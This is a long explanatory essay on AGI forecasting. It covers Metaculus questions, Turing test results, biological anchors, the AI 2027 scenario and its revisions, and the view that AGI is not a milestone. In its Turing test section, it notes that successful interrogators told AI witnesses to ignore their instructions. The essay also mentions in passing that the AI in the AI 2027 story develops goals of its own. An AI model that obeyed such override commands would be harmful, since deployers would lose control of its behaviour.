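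By 6 December, the general-AI date had moved another seven months earlier, and users had added the AI Futures Project's timelines update of 10 November to the key factors. Some users may have been following other forecasters instead of reacting to developments in AI. If so, the Metaculus date and the AI Futures Project's dates are not independent evidence.

### Four conditions, one date

The date depends on when AI meets the last of the four conditions. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of meeting each condition by some year. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that an AI able to meet one can meet them all, the chance is 80%. Real conditions are usually partly correlated. For example, better language models help with exams, programming and conversation, but may do little to help a robot assemble a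 model car.

The median date for meeting every condition on the list could be years later than the median for any single condition. For four independent conditions to have a 50% chance of all being met, each needs an 84% chance, so the median for the whole list is the date by which a forecaster would be fairly confident of each item.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that AI had reportedly met three of the four conditions in the question on weakly general AI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

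However, those are three different models, and the question asks for one system. A newer model could very likely do all three, but this would have to be tested. A trader on the prediction site Manifold had anticipated this problem and bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement.

The Turing test condition refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The AGI question requires only a test of the same type, so it can still be resolved, but the administrators will have to judge which test is similar enough.

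The question on weakly general AI was still open on 26 October 2026. The other conditions seem to be within reach of current models, so forecasting when the question will resolve mostly means forecasting when someone will run a general model on Montezuma's Revenge under the right rules and publish the result. AI companies have little reason to do this, so a delay would be almost no evidence of how capable their models are.

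General models have been getting better at similar games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, although it took about 112,000 steps. GPT-6 Astra then did well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between turns. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Neither result meets the Atari condition, but together they suggest that the Atari game is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

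Forecasts on different Metaculus questions are also hard to reconcile. On one question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Their median was 32.8 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in October 2026, when the middle range ran from about 8 months to almost 10 years. Adding 28.1 months to the forecast date for weakly general AI at the time, 3 September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030. The same page put general AI in November 2030, ten months after superintelligence.

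This is only a rough check, because medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with 1,900 for general AI. Still, the puzzle resembles the gap between tasks and occupations in the expert surveys. Forecasters may be imagining a superintelligence that runs in a data centre, and thinking about the robot requirement only when they read the conditions for general AI.

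### The Turing test as a milestone

Both questions include a version of the Turing test, which was the most famous milestone in AI long before people talked about AGI. Language models have now passed the test in its standard form, so we can see what happened afterwards.

Alan Turing proposed the "imitation game" in 1950, based on a parlour game in which a man tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the same paper, he predicted that in around the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People often quote this figure, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a prediction, not the criterion for passing.

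The prediction did not come true by the date it gave. Starting in the 1990s, chatbots competed for the Loebner Prize by trying to fool a panel of expert judges. The competition awarded smaller prizes every year, but according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), it ended in 2020 without ever awarding the grand prize, which was reserved for a system that passed robustly.

Turing left most details of his test open, including who the judges should be and how much they should know. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to settle these when they made a bet in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet against it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

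The rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) are much more demanding than a five-minute chat. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

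The rules also define a "human" as someone without genetic or machine enhancements beyond the level of 2001. A committee of three settles the remaining details. Kurzweil picks one member, Kapor picks another, and those two choose the third.

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test. It claimed to be 13 years old and writing in a second language, which gave it an excuse for strange answers. Kurzweil rejected the result, even though a pass would have helped the case for the bet. *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes his earlier prediction that machines able to pass "will not arrive on a single day", because people would define the test differently. He also predicted that observers would debunk the early claims.

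### The 2025 experiment

The first strong evidence of a pass came in March 2025 from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The cognitive scientists recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from the research platform Prolific. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, and then said which one was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the AI as the person half the time.

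Some of the models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were paying attention.

| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
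|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Across 1,023 games, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They could not reliably tell LLaMa with a persona from a human. Without a persona, neither model passed in both groups.

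Whether a model passed depends on the threshold. Turing predicted that by 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 without its persona meets that threshold, since interrogators correctly identified it as the machine in 64% of games. It fails the stricter test of being indistinguishable from a person, which requires interrogators to be right only about half the time.

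One objection is that the persona is a trick, since typos and slang are weak evidence of intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that in a three-way test the machine must seem more human than an actual person, so superficial mistakes can make it fail, but superficial style can't be enough to make it win. This seems too generous to the test, because if interrogators judge mostly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person whose style happens to be odd.

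The interrogators' behavior supports that worry. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see the reaction, or told the system to ignore its instructions. Some people thought ELIZA was human because its replies were rude. One of the best clues that a witness was human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and only indirectly measures its intelligence.

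Later experiments produced different results for different versions of the test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran it in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Over 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech. No AI system persuaded listeners that it was human more than 38% of the time in either English or Chinese, while real speakers did so 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

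### What followed from the pass

AGI forecasts changed very little after Jones and Bergen's paper reported a Turing test pass. The median date for weakly general AI, which has a Turing test among its conditions, was in 2026 just before the paper, 7 February 2027 by the end of June 2025, and 16 April 2027 on Metaculus' page for September. The date moved later, although the pass should have brought the milestone closer. Forecasters may have already expected the pass, or realized that the timing depended on the Atari game condition instead.

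Attention moved to harder versions of the test. In October 2025, seven months after the paper, Metaculus users still expected that no AI would pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges until May 2029. On Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), they gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass and Kurzweil would win the bet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI, and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to replace it.

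Forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a two-hour text test by the end of 2029, so conversation is unlikely to have been their main reason for putting general AI in June 2033. The general-AI version of the test is somewhat harder because it includes images and audio, but the model car is the more likely reason for the later date. 80,000 Hours notes that robotics is lagging behind the rest of AI.

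Passing the test may still matter for reasons unrelated to AGI. Jones and Bergen warn about "counterfeit people", systems that can pass for a human in a short conversation and could be used for fraud and misinformation. But that danger grows gradually as models get more convincing, so a model that fools people 45% of the time is nearly as useful to a fraudster as one that fools them 50% of the time.

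### Whether a flawed question is still worth asking

80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus's definition of general AI is too strict in one way and too loose in another. The robot condition could delay the date until long after AI can do remote office work. But the conditions don't include working independently on long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system might meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

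The forecasters are also unusually interested in AI, which seems to matter a lot. In 2022, 33 superforecasters who used the same definition gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. The definition can't explain this gap of almost two decades, but news partly does, because Samotsvety made its forecast a year later, after ChatGPT came out.

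80,000 Hours nevertheless defends the Metaculus graph as a record of a broader change. As with the expert surveys, changes in the forecast dates can be informative even if the dates are unreliable, because the definition stays fixed. This argument is good for the large shift in 2022 and 2023, when the median came forward by 25 years and other groups of forecasters moved in the same direction. It is weaker for shifts of a year or two, which can come from the passing of time or a change in who is forecasting. A date that depends mainly on robots may also barely change when AI improves in other ways.

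Tracking named individuals avoids the problem of a changing crowd. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median dates of researchers and forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts. It applies a common definition, that AI can automate most purely cognitive work at better quality, speed and cost than people offer, though FutureSearch admits that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely. It also rounds when forecasts were made to four points in time, so some updates from January 2026 appear under late 2025.

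Most people on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During the rest of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027, and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published an update moved their dates earlier.

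FutureSearch attributes the last turn in the forecasts to rapid progress at Anthropic, but this is an impression based on the timing. The forecasters also read each other's work, so their opinions aren't independent. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, because if they could, they should update now.

The Metaculus date for general AI hardly moved that spring, while the forecasts on FutureSearch's chart did. It was 2033 in February 2026, September 2032 in mid-March and February 2033 in June, and moved decisively only after that. Metaculus users may have been slower to react. Faster progress in software also gave the people on FutureSearch's chart a stronger reason to change their forecasts, because they were forecasting the automation of cognitive work, which, unlike the Metaculus question, doesn't require a robot.

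## Biological anchors and AI 2027: dates calculated from models

Survey respondents and Metaculus users can name a date without explaining how they chose it. Other forecasters calculate a date by estimating how much of something a milestone requires, such as computing power, and when AI developers will have that much. If the inputs are guesses, the result is no more certain than a guess. But when the date turns out to be wrong, other people can look for the input that caused the error.

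### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known calculation of this kind in 2020. It estimated when transformative AI, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive. Cotra reasoned that developers could train such a system once they could afford enough computation.

Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Cotra estimated how many FLOPs it would take to train transformative AI using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One anchor was the computing capacity of a human brain. Another, far larger, was the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. The amount also depended on how far ahead the AI would need to plan, so Cotra made separate estimates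 for planning horizons from seconds to years. She then weighted and combined the estimates.

The supply of "effective compute" grows every year because companies spend more on training, a dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Multiplying the three growth factors gives the overall growth. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much more is needed to reach the threshold. Cotra's calculation gave a median near 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

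### The input that failed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares the assumed growth in effective compute with what researchers have since measured. It uses John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The assumed growth in computing power below follows from the other two assumed figures.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured by Epoch AI |
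|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's, which gave a later date, but it shows how much the growth rate matters. Crox found a similar difference when he put the measured rates into Davidson's version, which moved its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

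Crox changed the growth rates and kept the same definition of the event, so the milestone did not cause this error. The estimate of what the milestone requires also matters less than it seems to, because at growth of 3.6x a year, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by less than two years. In the expert surveys, by contrast, changing the description of the milestone moved the median by at least 69 years.

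Most of the error came from the assumptions about algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched the accuracy of the 2012 model AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because, she argued, researchers can work directly on a benchmark like image recognition, but nobody had a transformative model to test improvements on.

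Even without that adjustment, 1.7x would have been far below the measured 3.0x. Alexander explains that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the report, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

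Several critics nearly identified the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as single values instead of ranges. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

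Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the anchors themselves. According to Alexander, they have little effect on the forecast date because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Using only the human-brain anchor, with a planning horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as using them all.

The measured growth rates contradict Cotra's inputs, but no event has yet contradicted her date of 2050, since transformative AI could still take that long. Alexander thinks the corrected date of 2030 is about right because it agrees with other current forecasts. He co-wrote AI 2027, so some of those forecasts come from his own colleagues.

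### The chain of milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of milestones instead of a single one. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain first develops a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. This speeds up research, which leads to a superhuman AI researcher and then to superintelligence, all within 2027.

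The time between milestones depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose human researchers alone would need four years to get from one milestone to the next, but AI makes their research five times as fast. The step then takes less than ten months, and the better AI that results makes the next step faster still. Many forecasters call this feedback process an intelligence explosion.

The group used two methods to calculate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that AI can complete, until it reached a level that seemed sufficient. The second estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between a benchmark and a real job. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the possibility that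 the model was wrong or incomplete.

The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, each time choosing what seemed most likely to happen next. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that many details were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

One reader pointed out that this way of writing also makes the dates too early. Suppose each of three steps will most likely take four months but could take much longer. A story that gives each step its most likely length lasts twelve months, but the most likely total is longer, because at least one step will probably run late.

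### Criticism of the model

The blogger titotal published a detailed technical critique in 2025. Much of the dispute was about whether the time horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same amount of time, or superexponentially, with each doubling shorter than the last.

At a steady six months per doubling, twenty doublings take ten years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years (6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months). Under this model, any milestone is therefore reached within five years, no matter how high the threshold. The argument for such a curve is that very long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for moderately long ones, but a few years of data can hardly confirm it.

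Lifland and his colleagues accepted part of the critique. They agreed that a graph they had shared online did not represent a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and thought it plausible that they should remove the research benchmark from the second method. They defended other choices, such as guessing the maximum score on that benchmark so they could fit a curve to the results, which they thought was better than fitting no curve. Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

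Disagreement about the curve continued with the group's next model. When a reader set it to plain exponential growth, its forecast for full automation of coding moved to 2042. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, listed this sensitivity to the curve's shape as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Another was that nobody knows how long a time horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite one would be enough.

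### Later dates, and how newspapers reported them

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the first model on 31 December 2025. It simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste (the ability to choose which experiments are worth running), and then the resulting acceleration. Its forecast date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the first model's, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point.

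The new model also changes the first milestone from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Automated Coder is slightly easier to achieve, so this change alone should have made the date earlier.

The table lists the main forecasts since April 2025. The group uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

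| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Statistic | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | AGI | Most likely year | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median | December 2030 |
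| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | Median | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not | During 2027 |
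| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | Probability of arrival before 2028 | 35–65% |

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the wrong rows. It reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in "the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027", which sounds like a delay of about five years.

But 2027 was the most likely year, while "early 2030s" matches Lifland's median. His median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, so his forecast for automated coding had moved by about two years, not five. Kokotajlo, the expert in the headline, had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, not the early 2030s. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

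The newspaper was right that the forecasts had moved later, and it quoted Kokotajlo's comment that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but it got the size of the shift wrong. The AI Futures Project published a correction of such reports, naming the Guardian and the Independent among others, and traced part of the confusion to the model's website. The site showed results from Lifland's inputs by default, so journalists took them for Kokotajlo's view. It now uses Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

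Comparisons over a longer period have a similar problem. In the group's record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moves from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. But the November 2020 entry is a forecast of the "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is about when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. The large change is surely real, but shifts of a year or two may come from differences between the milestones.

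### The dates move earlier again

By spring 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

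He also lowered the threshold. In January, he had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. At four months per doubling, cutting the threshold to a third brings the date forward by about half a year. So roughly a third of the shift came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires, and the rest from evidence about how fast AI was improving.

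In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods that don't need a time-horizon threshold. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that seems to fit an Automated Coder. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers 2x as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that the post mentions.

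| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x, as Anthropic staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x, his approximate lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder corresponds to 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Changing the threshold from 20x to 32x shifts the calculated date by less than four months, while the uncertainty about how much AI helps today shifts it by more than two and a half years. As with biological anchors, the date depends less on how the milestone is defined than on a quantity that people could in principle measure now.

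That quantity is hard to measure well. The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. It is a geometric mean, whereas the 1.25x figure from an earlier survey was the median for a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool. The estimate of how fast the gain is doubling therefore compares two different statistics, which is the same kind of mistake the newspapers made with the dates.

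All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo said that he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had used the methods.

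The August post also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and the forecasters had not all made the same assumption. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, although the group had described its timelines as slightly shorter. The median year can become earlier while the most likely year becomes later when a forecaster grows more confident, because probability moves from both ends of the range towards the middle.

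### The November 2026 forecast

That confidence lasted less than three months, until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) carried a subtitle saying that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7x as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of reaching that speed by November below 4%.

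The post focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues dated it in several ways:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
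| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and calls for the most caution. Fewer than one in 25 of the model's runs had reached 1.7x by November, so the method discards nearly all of them and relies on the few in which AI improved unusually fast. When the authors also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. They had not worked out why the original model was wrong, and warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made errors.

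The forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate, its biggest single source of evidence. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x corresponds to an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2x to 2.4x. The low end would have been much closer to the August model's predictions. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

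Some other forecasters reacted less strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change, but thought many people were only now accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. If he is right, part of the jump in November was a delayed reaction to older evidence.

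Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached an even more dramatic result than the AI Futures Project. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In 2020, her model had put the much vaguer milestone of transformative AI thirty years away.

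The new forecast is much stronger than the group's original one, although "after all" suggests a return to the original. In the original forecast, 2027 was only the most likely single year for AGI. Now the authors gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of that year. In August, Kokotajlo had put that chance at 23%, according to the reader who noticed the change in his most likely year.

### The case for dated milestones

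AI 2027 gives specific dates because, it says, claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". A detailed scenario can be wrong in ways that anyone can see. It also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that critics would have to be equally specific.

Kokotajlo also uses the scenario as a forecasting method. He writes down a detailed course of events, compares it with what happens, and adjusts the remaining dates to the observed pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from coding automation to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the pace was closer to 75%, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

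This method needs dated predictions, but most of the useful ones are about quantities that change by degrees, such as revenue and benchmark scores. The milestones are much harder to check. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, since no company is likely to make that choice. The largest revision so far, in November 2026, came from an estimate of the pace of research, not from AI reaching or missing a milestone in the chain.

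A milestone is still worth naming here, because if AI takes over AI research and makes further progress much faster, the milestone marks a real change and society has less time to react. But the change need not be sudden. In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding gradually, and Mowshowitz notes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun.

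A milestone can also trigger a decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks that it already has. A fixed number makes it harder for a company to keep postponing the decision, even though progress at 1.9x is hardly safer than progress at 2x.

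The AI Futures Project also wants its forecast to lead to action. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that happened, the condition behind the 2027 forecast would no longer hold, and nobody could tell whether the date had been right.

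## OpenAI's o3 and the argument that AGI is not a milestone

In April 2025, the same month that AI 2027 came out, OpenAI released its o3 model, and some commentators decided that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI had trained o3 to search the web and use other software while it reasoned, which let it handle tasks with several steps, such as researching products before a purchase. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick called o3 a jagged AGI. Others considered it a marginal improvement at best.

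Sceptics usually answer such claims by pointing out that AGI has no agreed definition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought this answer overlooked the question of whether AGI, if it is so momentous, should be obvious when it happens. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, argued that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the world, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

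In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean they think it is unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

### The comparison with a nuclear bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AGI to be as obvious an achievement as the atomic bomb or as sudden in its effects, though many people do. The Manhattan Project reached a real milestone when an explosion left no doubt that the physicists had succeeded. The bomb had immediate effects, first on the war and then on world politics.

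"AGI Is Not a Milestone" describes a hypothetical successor to o3 to show why the arrival of AGI would not be obvious. The successor has the same design as o3 but much more skill. It always finds the right web page, can run any code it needs, and plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail at many real jobs. Two people could agree on everything it can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

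Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind. Turning a general ability into a useful product takes much longer in some areas than in others. In spring 2025, for instance, no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although people find that task trivial.

### Three kinds of definition

Some definitions describe AGI by its impact. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would clearly be important, but whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on the world as well as on the AI. Medical researchers run experiments on patients, and if society does not let AI do that, no AI, however capable, can do the whole job. A laboratory test therefore can't detect this kind of AGI, and its effects will only be visible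 in the economy after AI has spread widely.

Other definitions concern a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect or learns the way people do. Researchers cannot observe these qualities directly, so they test behaviour instead, and developers then build systems that pass the tests without having the qualities. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so these definitions are too strict for anyone who mainly cares about AI's effects.

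The most common definitions of AGI use behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. These are easy to check, but developers can raise a score without making the system more useful.

People care about AGI because of its effects, but recognising it on release day requires a definition that describes the system itself. The effects depend on what people later build around the system and what they allow it to do, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could only identify AGI in retrospect.

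This conclusion is a little too strong. A definition can be useful without guaranteeing any effect, as long as systems that meet it usually have large effects. Whether any test predicts effects that well is an empirical question, and the variety of definitions doesn't settle it.

### Diffusion and power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects mainly because technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. Workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines can't yet do as the automated ones become cheap.

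"AGI is not a milestone" applies the same reasoning to competition between countries. It estimates that, as of 2025, Chinese AI companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread, a lead of a few months matters little, and the country that adopts AI most effectively gains more than the one that invents it first.

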